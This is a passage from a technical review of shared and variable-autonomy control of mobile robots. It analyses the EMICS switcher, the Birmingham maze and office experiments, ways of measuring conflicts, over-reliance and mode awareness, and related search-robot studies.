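Blended control seems to avoid this conflict, since neither the operator nor the software takes the robot away from the other. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) points out that, in Dragan and Srinivasa's formalism, switching is the special case where *a*, the software's share of the command, jumps between 0 and 1. In that sense, EMICS is a crude arbitration function.

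The result then depends on how the system sets *a*. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) observes that much of the research on shared control consists of new rules of thumb for setting it. Dragan and Srinivasa tied *a* to the software's confidence in its prediction. According to *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022), that confidence rises as the robot approaches the inferred goal. This makes sense for someone reaching for a cup, who needs the most help at the end. It works badly for an operator who passes close to the centre of an office on the way to a hazard sign, because the software's confidence in the wrong goal, the centre, would peak just as the operator tried to steer past it.

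Suppose *a* is 0.8, the operator is trying to hold the robot still beside the sign, and the software's command is 0.3 m/s towards the centre of the room. The robot moves off at 0.24 m/s. To keep it still, the operator would have to command 1.2 m/s in reverse, three times the robot's top speed. Under EMICS, the operator can at least press a button to regain full control for a few seconds.

Chiou and colleagues report that Dragan and Srinivasa found that people performed worse with assistance that was both forceful and wrong, and liked it less. Blending the person's command with the software's can also produce a worse result than following either one alone. For example, if an obstacle is straight ahead and the person steers left while the software steers equally hard to the right, averaging the two commands drives the robot into it.

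*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) describes an experiment in which monkeys steered a robot through a brain implant, either directly or with blended assistance. When the robot had covered about half the distance to its target, the target jumped to another place. If a monkey changed direction late, the software had often already assigned high confidence to the old target and overrode the new steering, which the researchers link to a drop in success. But signals from a brain implant are noisy, so a controller that followed every change of direction would also follow the noise.

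When an operator and the software disagree, the operator may be making a mistake or may know something the software doesn't. In the version of blending that Chiou and colleagues describe, the software corrects the operator more heavily the further the operator's command departs from the predicted goal. *BlenDAgger* (2026), a method for teaching robots by correcting them, does the reverse, giving the person more control when the two commands diverge, when the robot is in an unfamiliar situation, or when the person pushes the controls hard. This suits a teacher, who intervenes because the robot has gone wrong. It would suit a distracted operator less well, since steering towards a wall could also give the operator more control. The method also depends on active input, so an operator who wanted the robot to stay still would give it little information.

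Software can also conflict with the operator when the two divide a task instead of switching control. *Clinician-AI Collaboration in Endovascular Neurointerventions* (2026) tested ways of sharing control of a robot that steers a guidewire through a model of blood vessels. In one arrangement, the clinician rotated the wire while the software pushed it forward. The software could advance the wire before the clinician had finished turning it, and clinicians couldn't anticipate when it would. They had to adapt to the software because it chose its actions without regard to what they were trying to do.

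### Switchers since EMICS

Several newer switchers have replaced the fixed threshold, and not all of them respond to a lack of progress. Tava (2025), in *Learning When to Switch*, kept progress as the signal but had the software learn when to switch. His simulated agent moves through a maze by either exploring or heading straight to the target. It learns by trial and error when to change strategy, based on how much of the maze it has covered and how far away the target is. EMICS confuses these same two activities, but Tava's agent works alone and picks its own strategy, so it never has to work out someone else's.

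*Flip-Team*, the method in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (2026), uses expected cost to decide whether handing over control is worthwhile, given the state of the system and the likelihood that the person will override the software. It estimates that likelihood from the person's past interventions, so it doesn't have to assume, as EMICS does, that the operator will always go along with a switch. When the task was to keep a quadrotor drone at the right altitude, it achieved a lower cost than leaving either the human or the software in control throughout.

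That result has little bearing on the hazard sign. A person keeping a drone at a set altitude has little room for a purpose different from the software's, and the method treats the two as a team with one objective function to minimise. A record of past overrides could show that an operator often takes back control, but not whether the operator is reading or drawing at the moment.

Another line of work plans handovers in advance. Mouaddib, Zilberstein and Beynier (2009), in *Mixed-Initiative Decision Theoretic Planning for Cooperative Control*, built a planner that accounts for the time people need to shift their attention and take over. It plans when to request the operator's attention and when to transfer control, so it could in principle call the operator before the robot reached a difficult doorway, whereas EMICS reacts only after progress has suffered. Shekhar and colleagues continue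 this planning approach with a planner that tracks the operator's engagement. They deliberately leave out any model of what the operator believes or intends, to keep the calculations manageable. Their planner could therefore account for an operator who was slow to respond, but it can't directly represent one who had stopped to read a sign.

*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* (2022), the most direct successor to EMICS, tries to fill that gap with a switcher that uses information about the operator's state and intent. Either side can still completely override the other, so a wrong guess about intent could set off the same loop.

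## How collisions, conflicts and misplaced reliance are measured

Much of the experimental evidence on switching control of a mobile robot comes from variations on the design in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016). An operator takes a simulated robot through an 11 by 13.5 metre maze and back, using only a video feed and a map. On each leg, noise added to the laser range finder impairs the software once and a puzzle distracts the operator once. An operator who switches control at the right moments should therefore do better than one who never switches. The threshold in EMICS comes from the human-initiative runs in this experiment.

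### What each part of the course is for

The maze has a single route, and every operator starts with the same finished map. In an earlier experiment, the robot mapped the arena as it went, so people who explored in different directions saw different parts of the map at different times. The researchers also replaced the real robot with a simulation, because daylight changed the video and battery charge affected the robot's top speed.

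Random errors in the laser's distance readings make the software worse at locating the robot and avoiding obstacles, which gives the operator a reason to take over. In the 2016 design, this noise starts when the robot enters a set zone and stops when it leaves, so everyone meets it in the same place. In *Learning effects in variable autonomy human-robot systems*, Chiou, Talha and Stolkin (2023) had people repeat the course five times, so they ran the noise for 30 seconds at a random moment to keep people from learning where to expect it. Timed noise ends even if the operator does nothing, but a robot stuck in a noisy zone stays in the noise until someone drives it out.

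The puzzle is a mental-rotation task with ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional objects. For each card, the operator says whether the objects are identical but rotated, or mirror images. Other researchers had already tested the pictures, so each run could use different cards of equal difficulty. In a pilot, people told to do both tasks as well as they could either ignored the cards or answered at random and kept driving. The researchers then told participants to put the cards first and drive only if they could manage both, so that the distraction would show up in the driving.

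The noise and the cards never overlap, so one driver should always have the advantage. In the earlier example of the narrow passages, this would leave out the case where the sensors are noisy and the person is busy. Keeping the two problems separate makes good switching easier to recognise, but an operator in a real emergency may well face both at once.

Before the trials, each operator had to complete a training course in every control mode, within a time limit and without a collision, while coping with the noise and the cards. Otherwise, an operator who left the software in control because they couldn't steer might appear to trust it too much. Operators still improved after this training. In the experiment with five repeated runs, they were about 10 seconds faster on the last run than on the first, and an experimenter who knew the system well was another 7 to 10 seconds faster.

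People improve with practice, which favours whichever control mode they try last. The 2016 experiment compared three modes and counterbalanced them by dividing participants among all six possible orders. Counterbalancing works only if it covers every condition being compared. For their 2019 simulation study, Chiou and colleagues brought back 16 of the same people seven months later to try robot-initiative and mixed-initiative control. They varied the order of those two modes but took the human-initiative results from the first visit, so everyone had used human-initiative control first.

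Testing a separate group of people in each mode avoids this problem but takes more participants, because one group may happen to contain better drivers.

### Collisions and completion time

Collision counts show how risky it is to drive by hand while distracted. In the 2016 experiment, operators restricted to teleoperation averaged 2.43 collisions per run, against 0.57 when they could switch to autonomy. Recordings showed that most of the teleoperation collisions happened during the card task, when operators tried to drive and answer at the same time. Under-trust is one possible reason for a collision when the operator could have handed control to the robot but didn't.

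Collision counts are much less useful for measuring over-reliance, because the software's failures on these courses mainly slowed the robot down. Autonomous runs in 2016 took 484 seconds on average, compared with 430 for teleoperation, but had only a quarter as many collisions. In the experiment with repeated runs, every collision happened during teleoperation. An operator who wrongly leaves the software in control is therefore likely to finish slowly but without collisions.

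Many more kinds of trouble lengthen completion time, including a neglected robot, software stuck in the noise and a conflict over control, so the total can't show which one occurred. There may also be little room for improvement. By the fifth run under mixed-initiative control, participants took about 282 seconds and the expert took 272, a difference of less than 4%.

An operator can also save time by driving carelessly. To allow for this, the researchers combined the two measures in a score that adds 10 seconds for every collision, an idea they took from the RoboCup robot competitions. The means from the 2019 simulation give

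mixed-initiative: 374.2 + 10 × 0.38 = 378.0

robot-initiative: 392.3 + 10 × 0.81 = 400.4.

Collisions add only 4 seconds to one mode's score and 8 to the other's, and both scores are about 400. Driving time accounts for 18.1 of the 22.4 points between the two modes and collisions for 4.3, so the score mostly measures completion time. That depends on the penalty. At 60 seconds per collision, collisions would contribute 25.8 points to the gap, more than driving time does. Even 60 seconds might be too low inside a reactor building, where a crash could mean losing the robot.

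### How many runs it takes to see a difference

Chiou and colleagues found no significant difference in collisions between the control modes in that simulation, although the mean under robot-initiative control was more than twice the mean under mixed-initiative control. A sample-size calculation shows how little this null result means. For two independent groups, the number of runs needed in each is roughly

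*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*V*₁ + *V*₂) / (*m*₁ − *m*₂)²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the mean counts and *V*₁ and *V*₂ their variances. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists.

If collisions happen independently and at the same rate for everyone, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. The variances are then 0.38 and 0.81, which add up to 1.19, and *n* is about 51. The reported standard deviations were 0.6 and 1.5, which give variances of 0.36 and 2.25 and raise *n* to about 111. The larger variance is nearly three times what a Poisson distribution would give, possibly because a few operators had most of the collisions.

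Testing the same people in both modes can reduce the number of participants needed, because a clumsy driver tends to be clumsy in both. The reduction depends on how strongly people's collision counts in the two modes correlate.

| Assumption | Needed |
|---|---|
| Poisson counts, separate groups | 51 runs per condition |
| Reported spreads, separate groups | 111 runs per condition |
| Reported spreads, same people, correlation 0.5 | 73 people |
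| Reported spreads, same people, perfect correlation | 35 people |

The study had 16 people, fewer than half the number it would have needed even with a perfect correlation. The formula is rough for counts this low, but a more exact one would probably still show that the sample was too small. Collision counts can reveal larger differences. In 2016, teleoperation and human-initiative control differed by 1.86 collisions per run, and 23 people were enough to detect this.

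### Who switched, and who drove

A high number of switches may indicate conflict, or just an operator who tends to switch often. In the 2019 simulation, runs under mixed-initiative control averaged 13.6 switches, of which the software made only 1.3. People who had switched often when only they could switch also did so under mixed-initiative control (correlation 0.85), so the total mostly reflected personal style.

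Recording who made each switch helps, but the cause can still be unclear. In the Birmingham trials with the real robot, runs in which EMICS made more switches took longer (correlation 0.68). Conflict may have slowed those operators down, or slow operators may have triggered EMICS more often. Chiou and colleagues mention both explanations, but the switch counts aren't enough to distinguish between them.

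The share of time in autonomous navigation doesn't show whether the operator relied on the software at the right times. In a 280-second run with 30 seconds of noise and a separate 30 seconds of puzzles, one operator might drive by hand only during the noise, and another only during the puzzles. Both leave the software in control 89% of the time, although the first switches well and the second does the opposite. To tell the two apart, researchers must calculate the share separately for each situation.

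The share of time an expert spends using autonomous navigation might serve as a benchmark for reliance. Under mixed-initiative control in the repeated-runs experiment, the expert used autonomous navigation 58.8% of the time. Participants used it 77% of the time on their last run and took longer to finish, so they may have relied on it too much. But the expert was also better at steering, so the best share for a novice is probably higher, and one run by one person is a weak benchmark.

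Correlations between this share and performance can also mislead, because they can arise without over-reliance. In the 2019 simulation, people with more autonomous time had worse scores under mixed-initiative control (correlation 0.63), but also under robot-initiative control (0.53), where the operator had no say in who drove. A robot that gets stuck under software control accumulates more autonomous time and more total time, whoever chose the mode.

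### Puzzles, workload and trust

The secondary task measures how much attention the operator has left over from the robot. In a 2016 study, people needed 33 seconds for a set of cards when they had no robot to look after, and 39.5 seconds when the software was driving the robot. Just having the robot in the background apparently slowed them down.

People who get through the cards at full speed while the robot is moving may have stopped watching it. In the 2019 simulation, people reached that speed whenever the software could switch, and one said they could "completely neglect the robot". Their speed could reflect over-reliance, sensible use of a robot that needed no watching, or practice at the cards.

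Puzzle times also depend on the instructions. In *Experimental Evaluation of Model Predictive Mixed-Initiative Variable Autonomy Systems*, Ramesh, Braun and colleagues (2023) reversed the 2016 priorities, telling participants to put the robot's safety first and do the puzzles only when they had time. A slow answer under these instructions may come from careful driving, whereas under the 2016 instructions it suggests that the robot was still a distraction. Puzzle times from the two kinds of experiment therefore can't be compared directly.

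Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill in after each run that covers mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. Conflict ought to increase effort and frustration, but one overall score for a whole run can hide this. Ramesh and colleagues found no significant difference in workload between two switchers that differed greatly in conflicts. In *A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics*, the overall score also didn't separate two switchers, though the effort and frustration ratings nearly did. A low workload score doesn't rule out over-reliance, since an operator who has stopped monitoring the robot has less to do.

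Trust questionnaires can show that trust has risen or fallen. To show that it is misplaced, researchers need to compare it with how well the software drives, which is difficult because a rating of four out of five doesn't correspond to any particular success rate. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used bets to relate trust more closely to a success rate. In the study, 326 people watched videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the bin. Before each video, they staked two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss. Those who chose the robot presumably thought it had at least an even chance of succeeding.

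An experimenter could ask operators to bet on whether the software will get through the next doorway, and then check how often it does. A single bet shows only whether a person puts the chance of success above or below 50%, so Violette and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence, which reintroduces some of the weakness of a questionnaire. They also found that people don't always recognise a failure. When the robot threw away a reusable thermos instead of the bottle, 42% of viewers took it for a success. An operator who misses a failure has no reason to trust the software less afterwards.

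### Two ways to count a conflict

Ramesh and colleagues counted conflicts for control in two ways. They told participants that the software had the same authority as they did and might make switches they disagreed with, and asked them to say "Conflict" aloud when this happened. In case participants forgot to speak, the experimenter also counted every time they overrode a software switch within two seconds.

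People may well forget to report a conflict when they are busy, and in this experiment they were also answering the puzzles aloud. The spoken count also depends on what each person regards as a conflict. One person may report every unwelcome switch, while another reports only the third in a row. People may also be quicker to find disagreements if the experimenter has told them to expect some.

The two-second rule is the same for everyone but records only quick overrides. It misses an operator who looks up from a puzzle five seconds later and takes back control, and one who dislikes the switch but puts up with it. It also leaves out cases where the software overrides the operator's choice. Chiou and colleagues thought the conflicts in Birmingham unfolded over several seconds, so two seconds may be too short. A longer window would catch more slow overrides, but also more cases where the operator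 switched because the situation had changed.

The rule can also misclassify mode confusion as conflict. In the earlier toggle-button example, the operator tried to take over just after the software had switched to teleoperation, and so accidentally gave control back to the software. The experimenter would count an override, although the operator and the software had both chosen manual driving.

With the EMICS switcher, the experimenter counted an average of 6.4 conflicts per run, while the operators reported 3.9. Compared with EMICS, a rival switcher reduced conflicts by about two-thirds on the experimenter's count, but only by a little over half on the operators' count.

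*A Hierarchical Variable Autonomy Mixed-Initiative Framework for Human-Robot Teaming in Mobile Robotics* reports two similar counts of conflicts with EMICS, 9.9 and 9.0 per run. Participants announced conflicts as they noticed them, while experimenters judged for themselves when a conflict had occurred, with no stated time limit. If the experimenters could hear the announcements, the two counts were not independent, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are accurate.

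### Asking which mode is active

None of these measures can identify mode confusion by itself. An operator who is mistaken about whether they or the robot is driving may lose time, hit a wall, or get through the run by luck. Asking operators which mode is active would test for confusion directly, but none of the switching experiments described in this section lists that question among its measures.

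Mode awareness has received less attention in robotics than in cars or aircraft. In *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021) found 103 relevant publications from 2011 onwards, only 16 of which concerned human-robot interaction. Researchers in the three fields assessed awareness through performance data, observation, eye tracking, questionnaires and interviews. Eye tracking can show that an operator looked at the mode display, but not that they took in what it showed.

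The closest example in robot navigation is *Shared Understanding for Collaborative Control* (Bruemmer, Few and colleagues, 2005). In a preliminary experiment, most participants felt they had a high level of control, but some wrote on questionnaires that the robot's initiative confused them. Video recordings suggested that the source was a behaviour the robot started on its own to get unstuck, which could lead to a "fight for control" with the operator. The team changed the robot so that it asked permission first. The questionnaires revealed uncertainty about what the robot would do, but they didn't test whether participants knew which mode was active.

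Some probes test awareness of the robot's surroundings instead. *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver* (2021) describes an experiment in which 20 people drove a robot at two levels of automation, with a tripping hazard on the floor in the robot's path. Nine people noticed it at the higher level and eight at the lower, so more than half missed it at each level. Noticing the hazard doesn't show that a person knew who was driving.

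To test mode awareness directly, an experimenter could freeze the simulation, blank the screen and ask who is driving. With only two modes, people who don't know will guess right half the time, so 90% correct answers would mean that only about 80% knew. With 1.3 software switches in a 374-second run, a freeze at a random moment would come within ten seconds after a switch only about 3% of the time. The experimenter would therefore have to time some freezes to follow software switches soon after they happen, and others for different moments so that participants couldn't infer from a freeze that the mode had just changed.

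Existing recordings might also help measure mode confusion. The 2016 experiment logged the active mode at every step, along with the operator's joystick movements. An operator who pushes the joystick while the software is driving may believe they are in control. Counting these pushes wouldn't interrupt anyone, though some operators may push the joystick out of habit or to check who has control.

### When the software never fails

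Suppose two operators leave the software in control for a whole run, but only one watches the robot and is ready to take over. If the software drives well throughout, both runs take the same time, with no collisions and the same share of autonomous driving. The difference in attention affects these measures only when the software fails, so no number of failure-free runs can show which operator would catch a failure.

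Low collision counts can't rule out over-reliance, because although the noise in the standard course makes the software perform worse, the operators know it is coming and have practised dealing with it. Chiou and colleagues acknowledge that their repeated-runs experiment lacked surprise, since people knew there would be noise and puzzles even if they didn't know exactly when. Operators who expect trouble may monitor the robot much better than those who have seen it work for hours.

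A better test of over-reliance needs situations in which automatic control is known to be the worse choice. *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022) uses a simple simulation that includes such situations. People guide a robot across a grid and can switch between manual and automatic control at any time. Debris on the grid pushes the robot off course only under automatic control, so a log of which control mode was active at each patch of debris could reveal over-reliance even in a run that ended well.

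## Experiments on who should be allowed to switch control

The simplest control switcher is a button that only the operator can press. Experiments in Birmingham from 2016 onwards tested whether such a button works better than leaving one driver in control throughout, and then whether letting the software switch as well helps. The button did well in both experiments that compared it with teleoperation. The benefit of software switching is much less certain, and depends on how much the operators had practised and what they were trying to do.

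### A button against no button

In the 2016 maze experiment, Chiou and colleagues compared human-initiative control, in which the operator switched levels with a button, against teleoperation alone and autonomous navigation alone. Each of the 24 participants drove once in each mode, and 23 produced usable data.

With the button, operators took 414 seconds on average, against 430 for teleoperation and 484 for autonomous navigation. Both differences were statistically significant. Compared with teleoperation, the button reduced the average time by less than 4%, but it cut collisions by about three-quarters, to roughly the level of autonomous navigation.

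The autonomous runs also included some human help. If the robot got stuck in a corner, the experimenter told the operator to free it with the joystick. Some runs might never have finished otherwise, so the 484-second figure, if anything, overstates how well the software performed on its own.

Deciding when to switch took some effort. Operators rated their workload at 41.4 when they could switch with the button, compared with 35.2 for autonomous navigation and 47.8 for teleoperation. They described human-initiative control as "more stressful and demanding" but also "more fun", and many strongly preferred it. They did the puzzles at about the same speed in all three modes.

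*Human-initiative variable autonomy* (Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues, 2016) examined how often these operators switched between the two levels of automation and how long they spent at each. The team later reported that people who switched more did no better or worse at driving or at the puzzles. This result did not settle whether software could make better use of the same two levels.

### Letting the software switch too

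For their 2019 simulation study, Chiou and colleagues brought 16 of these people back to the maze. Their times averaged 374 seconds under mixed initiative and 392 under robot initiative, compared with 419 under human initiative seven months earlier. All three differences in time were significant, but the differences in collisions were not.

Because robot-initiative control was faster than human-initiative control, the researchers conclude that EMICS timed switches at least as well as the operators did. They point out that practice at switching couldn't have helped operators under robot-initiative control, where they weren't allowed to switch. But practice at steering, setting goals on the map or solving the puzzles could still have helped them.

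Only the comparison between mixed and robot initiative avoids the seven-month gap, because people used both modes on the same visit. They were 18 seconds faster under mixed initiative. The software could switch control in both modes, but only mixed initiative also gave the operator a button to do so. The experiment therefore best supports the claim that adding the button improves on software switching alone. It is much weaker evidence that software switching improves on the button alone, which a designer would need to know before adding EMICS to a robot that already has a button.

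The button may have helped because EMICS switches control only after progress has suffered, whereas an operator can take over as soon as the laser readings look noisy. Robot-initiative runs averaged 3.1 switches, against 10.4 under human initiative, and the researchers suggest that many of the operators' switches were redundant. But if the button saved the 18 seconds, some of those switches must have been useful.

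Under mixed initiative, the software made only 1.3 switches per run, and it made none for four of the 16 people. To account for the whole 44-second advantage over human initiative, each software switch would have to save about 34 seconds. A switch could save that much if an operator forgot to hand over control before a set of puzzles, because the robot would stand idle for about 35 seconds unless EMICS detected the problem and started it moving. But nearly every software switch would have to prevent a delay like this. Comparing the four people who got no software switches with the other twelve would help test this explanation. If the four improved as much as the others, practice would be the likelier cause.

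### How much practice could explain

Chiou and colleagues' 2023 paper measured improvement over five repeated runs, which gives a rough idea of the effect of practice. Participants improved by about 3.5%, and the expert was 6% to 7% faster than the participants had been on their first run. A 3.5% improvement on a time of 419 seconds would be about 15 seconds. If everyone had returned to the maze as good as the expert, practice would account for 26 to 28 seconds. That would explain all of robot initiative's 26-second advantage over human initiative, but only part of mixed initiative's 44-second advantage. The estimate is crude, because the courses differed and people may forget a lot in seven months.

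The same experiment compared human and mixed initiative in two separate groups of ten, so nobody had already practised in the other mode. On the last run, people averaged 280.1 seconds under human initiative and 281.6 under mixed initiative. Times varied so little within each group that a true advantage for mixed initiative of more than about 4 seconds would be surprising. The researchers concluded that learning partly explained the earlier gain.

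This course may have given the software too little to do. The puzzles took up only 30 seconds of each run, and the software switched control an average of 1.3 times on the first run and 0.6 times on the last. The researchers suggest that a more complex task might show a greater benefit from mixed initiative.

### Neglecting the robot

One participant in the 2019 simulation said they felt able to neglect the robot because it would at least "do something meaningful". In informal conversations, most of the others also said they trusted EMICS to take over and make progress if necessary. Such neglect could be useful delegation or the start of over-reliance.

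Delegating control to the software was mostly useful on this course. The sensor noise never coincided with the puzzles, so the software drove better than an operator who was looking at the cards. If the software got stuck, EMICS would sound an alarm and hand control back to the operator.

The same habit could be harmful elsewhere, because these operators had learned to trust the robot on a course where they could safely neglect it during the puzzles. EMICS also detects only slow progress, so if the software lost track of the robot's position but kept up its speed, the error might stay small and the operator would hear no alarm. An experimenter could test whether delegation had turned into over-reliance by starting the noise while people were busy with the cards and measuring how long they took to notice.

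The puzzle results are inconclusive. People took 40 seconds over a set of cards under human initiative, 34.5 seconds under mixed initiative and 33.2 seconds under robot initiative, but practice since their first visit could explain the difference.

In the repeated-runs experiment, the mixed-initiative group averaged 6.6 correct answers in a test without the robot and 8.5 on the last run with it. The researchers think this group had learned to rely on the switcher. But the human-initiative group went from 9.0 to 9.4, so the mixed-initiative group may just have been catching up.

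### A real robot in an office building

The Birmingham building search, also part of the 2019 study, is a fairer test of software switching. Twelve people each drove the real robot under teleoperation, human initiative and mixed initiative, and the researchers used every possible order of the three modes. Eight of the twelve had taken part in the earlier simulation work, but this gave no mode an advantage.

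Human initiative was fastest at 328 seconds, followed by mixed initiative at 350 and teleoperation at 366. Only the difference between human initiative and teleoperation was significant.

This result doesn't show that human and mixed initiative perform equally well. The reported analysis of variance implies a standard error of about 10 seconds for the difference between two modes, so adding software switching could have slowed people down by anywhere from about zero to more than 40 seconds. In this building, the software's switches more likely slowed people down than helped them.

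Collisions were too rare to compare, with three under teleoperation and one in each of the other modes. Both the preprint and the journal version, Chiou (2021), give the standard deviation of the teleoperation count as 4.52. That is impossible, because three collisions in twelve runs can't produce a standard deviation above 0.87, even if one person had all three. If three people had one each, it would be 0.452, so the decimal point is almost certainly in the wrong place.

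The three experiments that compare human with mixed initiative give different answers on both time and workload.

| Experiment | How people met the two modes | Time, human / mixed (s) | Workload, human / mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated maze, 2019 | Same 16 people, human initiative seven months earlier | 418.5 / 374.2 | 43.6 / 33.2 |
| Office building, 2019 | Same 12 people, order varied | 327.9 / 349.5 | 25.9 / 29.9 |
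| Repeated runs, 2023 (times from last run) | Separate groups of 10 | 280.1 / 281.6 | 31.0 / 37.5 |

Mixed initiative was better only in the experiment where every participant had used human initiative first. In the other two experiments, its average time and workload were slightly but not significantly worse. Practice would produce this pattern, but the tasks also differed, so the results don't prove that practice was the cause.

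Some people in the building thought software switching was redundant because the button was easy enough to use. Their view was reasonable, since they were healthy, alert and in contact with the robot.

### Why more software switches went with slower runs

Chiou and colleagues attribute the disappointing result in the building mainly to conflicts for control, like the one beside the hazard sign. They write that the repeated switching confused operators about what they should do. This is the closest their experiments come to evidence of mode confusion, but they inferred the confusion rather than measuring it.

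The number of switches rose significantly, from 9.1 per run under human initiative, when only operators could switch, to 15.1 under mixed initiative. EMICS made 3.4 of the 15.1, and operators made the other 11.7. The operators' 2.6 additional switches are roughly what one would expect if they reversed most of the software's switches.

But something other than conflict could also explain the extra switches. With only two levels, someone has to switch back before the operator can drive by hand again, whether that happens at once or a minute later. In the simulated maze, where the researchers think there was little conflict, operators also made about two more switches under mixed initiative than under human initiative, though the increase was not significant.

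Runs with more software switches took longer (correlation 0.68). Conflicts may have slowed operators down, or operators who were already slow may have triggered EMICS more often. In the second case, the software might have shortened their runs.

Longer runs also leave more time for switches, but this probably explains only a small part of the correlation. EMICS switched about once every 102 seconds. At that rate, a run 36 seconds (one standard deviation) longer than average would contain about 0.35 extra switches, whereas the correlation implies about 1.25. With only twelve people, though, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.9.

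The same twelve people also drove under human initiative, so the existing data could help distinguish conflict from slow driving. If the people who later got the most software switches were also slow under human initiative, they were probably just slow drivers. If they were slow only when EMICS could intervene, conflict would be the better explanation.

### Two hundred searchers

Mixed initiative did better in a simulated wilderness search in *On Using Mixed-Initiative Control* (Hardin and Goodrich, 2009). One person supervised 200 robotic searchers and had ten minutes to find five missing people. Each had left ten belongings nearby, and the map also contained hundreds of irrelevant objects. When a searcher found something, the supervisor decided whether to keep or reject it.

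Hardin and Goodrich compared human-initiative, robot-initiative and mixed-initiative control of the searchers' level of autonomy, using different terms. The level set how much the searchers decided for themselves about where to search. At the highest level, they chose their own areas and swept them in widely spaced lines. At the middle level, they searched closely around a belonging until they found its owner. At the lowest level, they searched an area the supervisor had assigned and then waited for orders.

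In their first experiment, with 12 participants, the three arrangements did not differ significantly in how well they found missing people. For the second, with 18 participants, the researchers slowed the searchers and halved their chance of noticing an object, so that the searchers' coarse strategy would succeed less often and the supervisor's judgement would matter more. This put robot initiative at a disadvantage from the start, and the fewest missing people were found under that arrangement.

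Mixed initiative had the highest probability of success, at about 57%. This calculated figure combines the chance that a missing person was in a given place with the chance that passing searchers would notice them. Mixed and human initiative tied for the most people actually found.

The clearest advantage of mixed initiative over human initiative was that it made the supervisor's job easier. Under human initiative, searchers were idle 18% of the time, often because the supervisor was busy or hadn't noticed that they had finished. Under mixed initiative, they found new tasks on their own. Supervisors spent less effort managing them and took 550 time steps to classify an object, compared with 923 under human initiative.

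Supervisors often overrode the searchers' choices, so there were many chances for conflict. Supervisors sometimes made things worse by sending searchers from far away when others were closer. But with 200 searchers, a bad order wasted the time of only a few. By contrast, when an operator and EMICS disagree about a single robot, one of them has to stop what it is doing.

The searchers also had better information about what the supervisor wanted than EMICS has about its operator. They began a close search when the supervisor confirmed that an object belonged to a missing person, and they finished each assigned area before choosing another. EMICS must infer from the robot's speed whether the operator needs help, and it can interrupt at any moment.

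Hardin and Goodrich attribute the success to three conditions: the supervisor and searchers were good at different things, the searchers could make progress without waiting for orders, and the interface made it easy to see and change what the searchers were doing. The Birmingham robot met the first two conditions at least some of the time, so those two alone are not enough to prevent conflict over a single robot.

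### The Idaho experiments

Researchers at the Idaho National Laboratory also described their robots as mixed-initiative, and found large benefits when the robot did more of the driving. In *I call shotgun!*, Bruemmer, Boring and colleagues (2004) tested more than 100 novices on a search task. The novices did better when the robot drove than when they drove with its help, and best when they concentrated on the search and gave the robot only occasional directions.

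In 2005, Bruemmer and colleagues described in detail what appears to be the same experiment, along with two others. None of the three tested who should be allowed to change the level of autonomy, because each participant stayed at one level throughout. In "safe mode", the operator steered and the robot intervened only to prevent collisions. In "shared mode", the robot drove itself but temporarily yielded control whenever the operator used the joystick.

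The 107 participants in the first experiment were visitors to a science exhibition, aged 3 to 78, with an average age of 14. They had 60 seconds to find five objects and no chance to practise. Those in shared mode found an average of 2.87 objects, compared with 2.35 for those in safe mode. Driving well is hard with only a minute on an unfamiliar joystick, so the result may not apply to trained operators.

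In the third experiment, people had more time and less to do. Twenty teams of six searched an indoor maze for three mannequins, with separate pairs of people to drive, operate the camera and navigate. Teams in shared mode took 467 seconds on average, 27% less than the 641 seconds in safe mode. Their drivers also tried to steer towards obstacles less often. Letting the robot drive can therefore help even when the human driver has no other task.

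In a 2016 experiment in Birmingham, by contrast, autonomous navigation was slower than teleoperation. The operators had first passed a driving test, and the researchers had added noise to the robot's sensors. The Idaho robot was also easier to correct. Its operators could redirect it with a push on the joystick, and it then carried on driving, whereas the Birmingham operators could only click on a new goal during autonomous navigation. Any of these differences could explain the opposite result.

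Some of the Idaho drivers may have trusted the robot too much. When teammates told them to turn, they sometimes refused, saying it was better to let the robot choose the path. The navigators had a paper map showing where the mannequins were, while the robot chose its path from what it sensed nearby. Bruemmer and colleagues mention these refusals only as anecdotes and don't report whether refusing slowed the teams down.

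An earlier Idaho study did let people change levels during the task. As Chiou and colleagues describe it, Marble and colleagues (2004) gave participants 20 minutes to get used to a search robot, followed by sample tasks until they felt ready. Some still rejected the more autonomous modes and kept to the manual ones. The researchers thought too little training might be the reason. Avoiding these modes could be a sign of under-trust, but people who don't yet understand a mode may be right to avoid it.

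### Comparisons from 2025

Two experiments from 2025 come close to testing who should switch control, but neither compares human-initiative with mixed-initiative switching in navigation. In *Sharing but Not Caring*, Kalliokoski, Center and colleagues (2025) let users of a telepresence robot switch between direct and automated control, and compared this with a form of shared control in which the robot drove itself and users could influence its path. In two studies with 20 people each, shared control was no less efficient than switching, but it didn't significantly reduce workload. Only the user could switch control, so the results don't show what happens when software can switch too.

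*LAMS* (2025) let software switch control, but on a robot arm. The operator's controller could move the arm in only a few ways at a time, and a language model chose which set of movements the controller operated. In a study with ten people, this led to fewer manual switches than two other methods. The researchers didn't analyse completion times, because they thought these depended mainly on how attentive people were and how familiar they were with the task. The study therefore can't show whether the operators did the task any better.

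## Experiments that count conflicts and test ways to reduce them

EMICS may conflict with operators because it has no information about what they are doing, because it switches only after progress has suffered, or because neither side can refuse a switch. Researchers in Birmingham and Karlsruhe have built a different switcher for each possible cause and compared each one with EMICS. A drop in conflicts supports the corresponding explanation only if nothing else about the switcher changed, and usually something else did.

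### Detecting attention and intent

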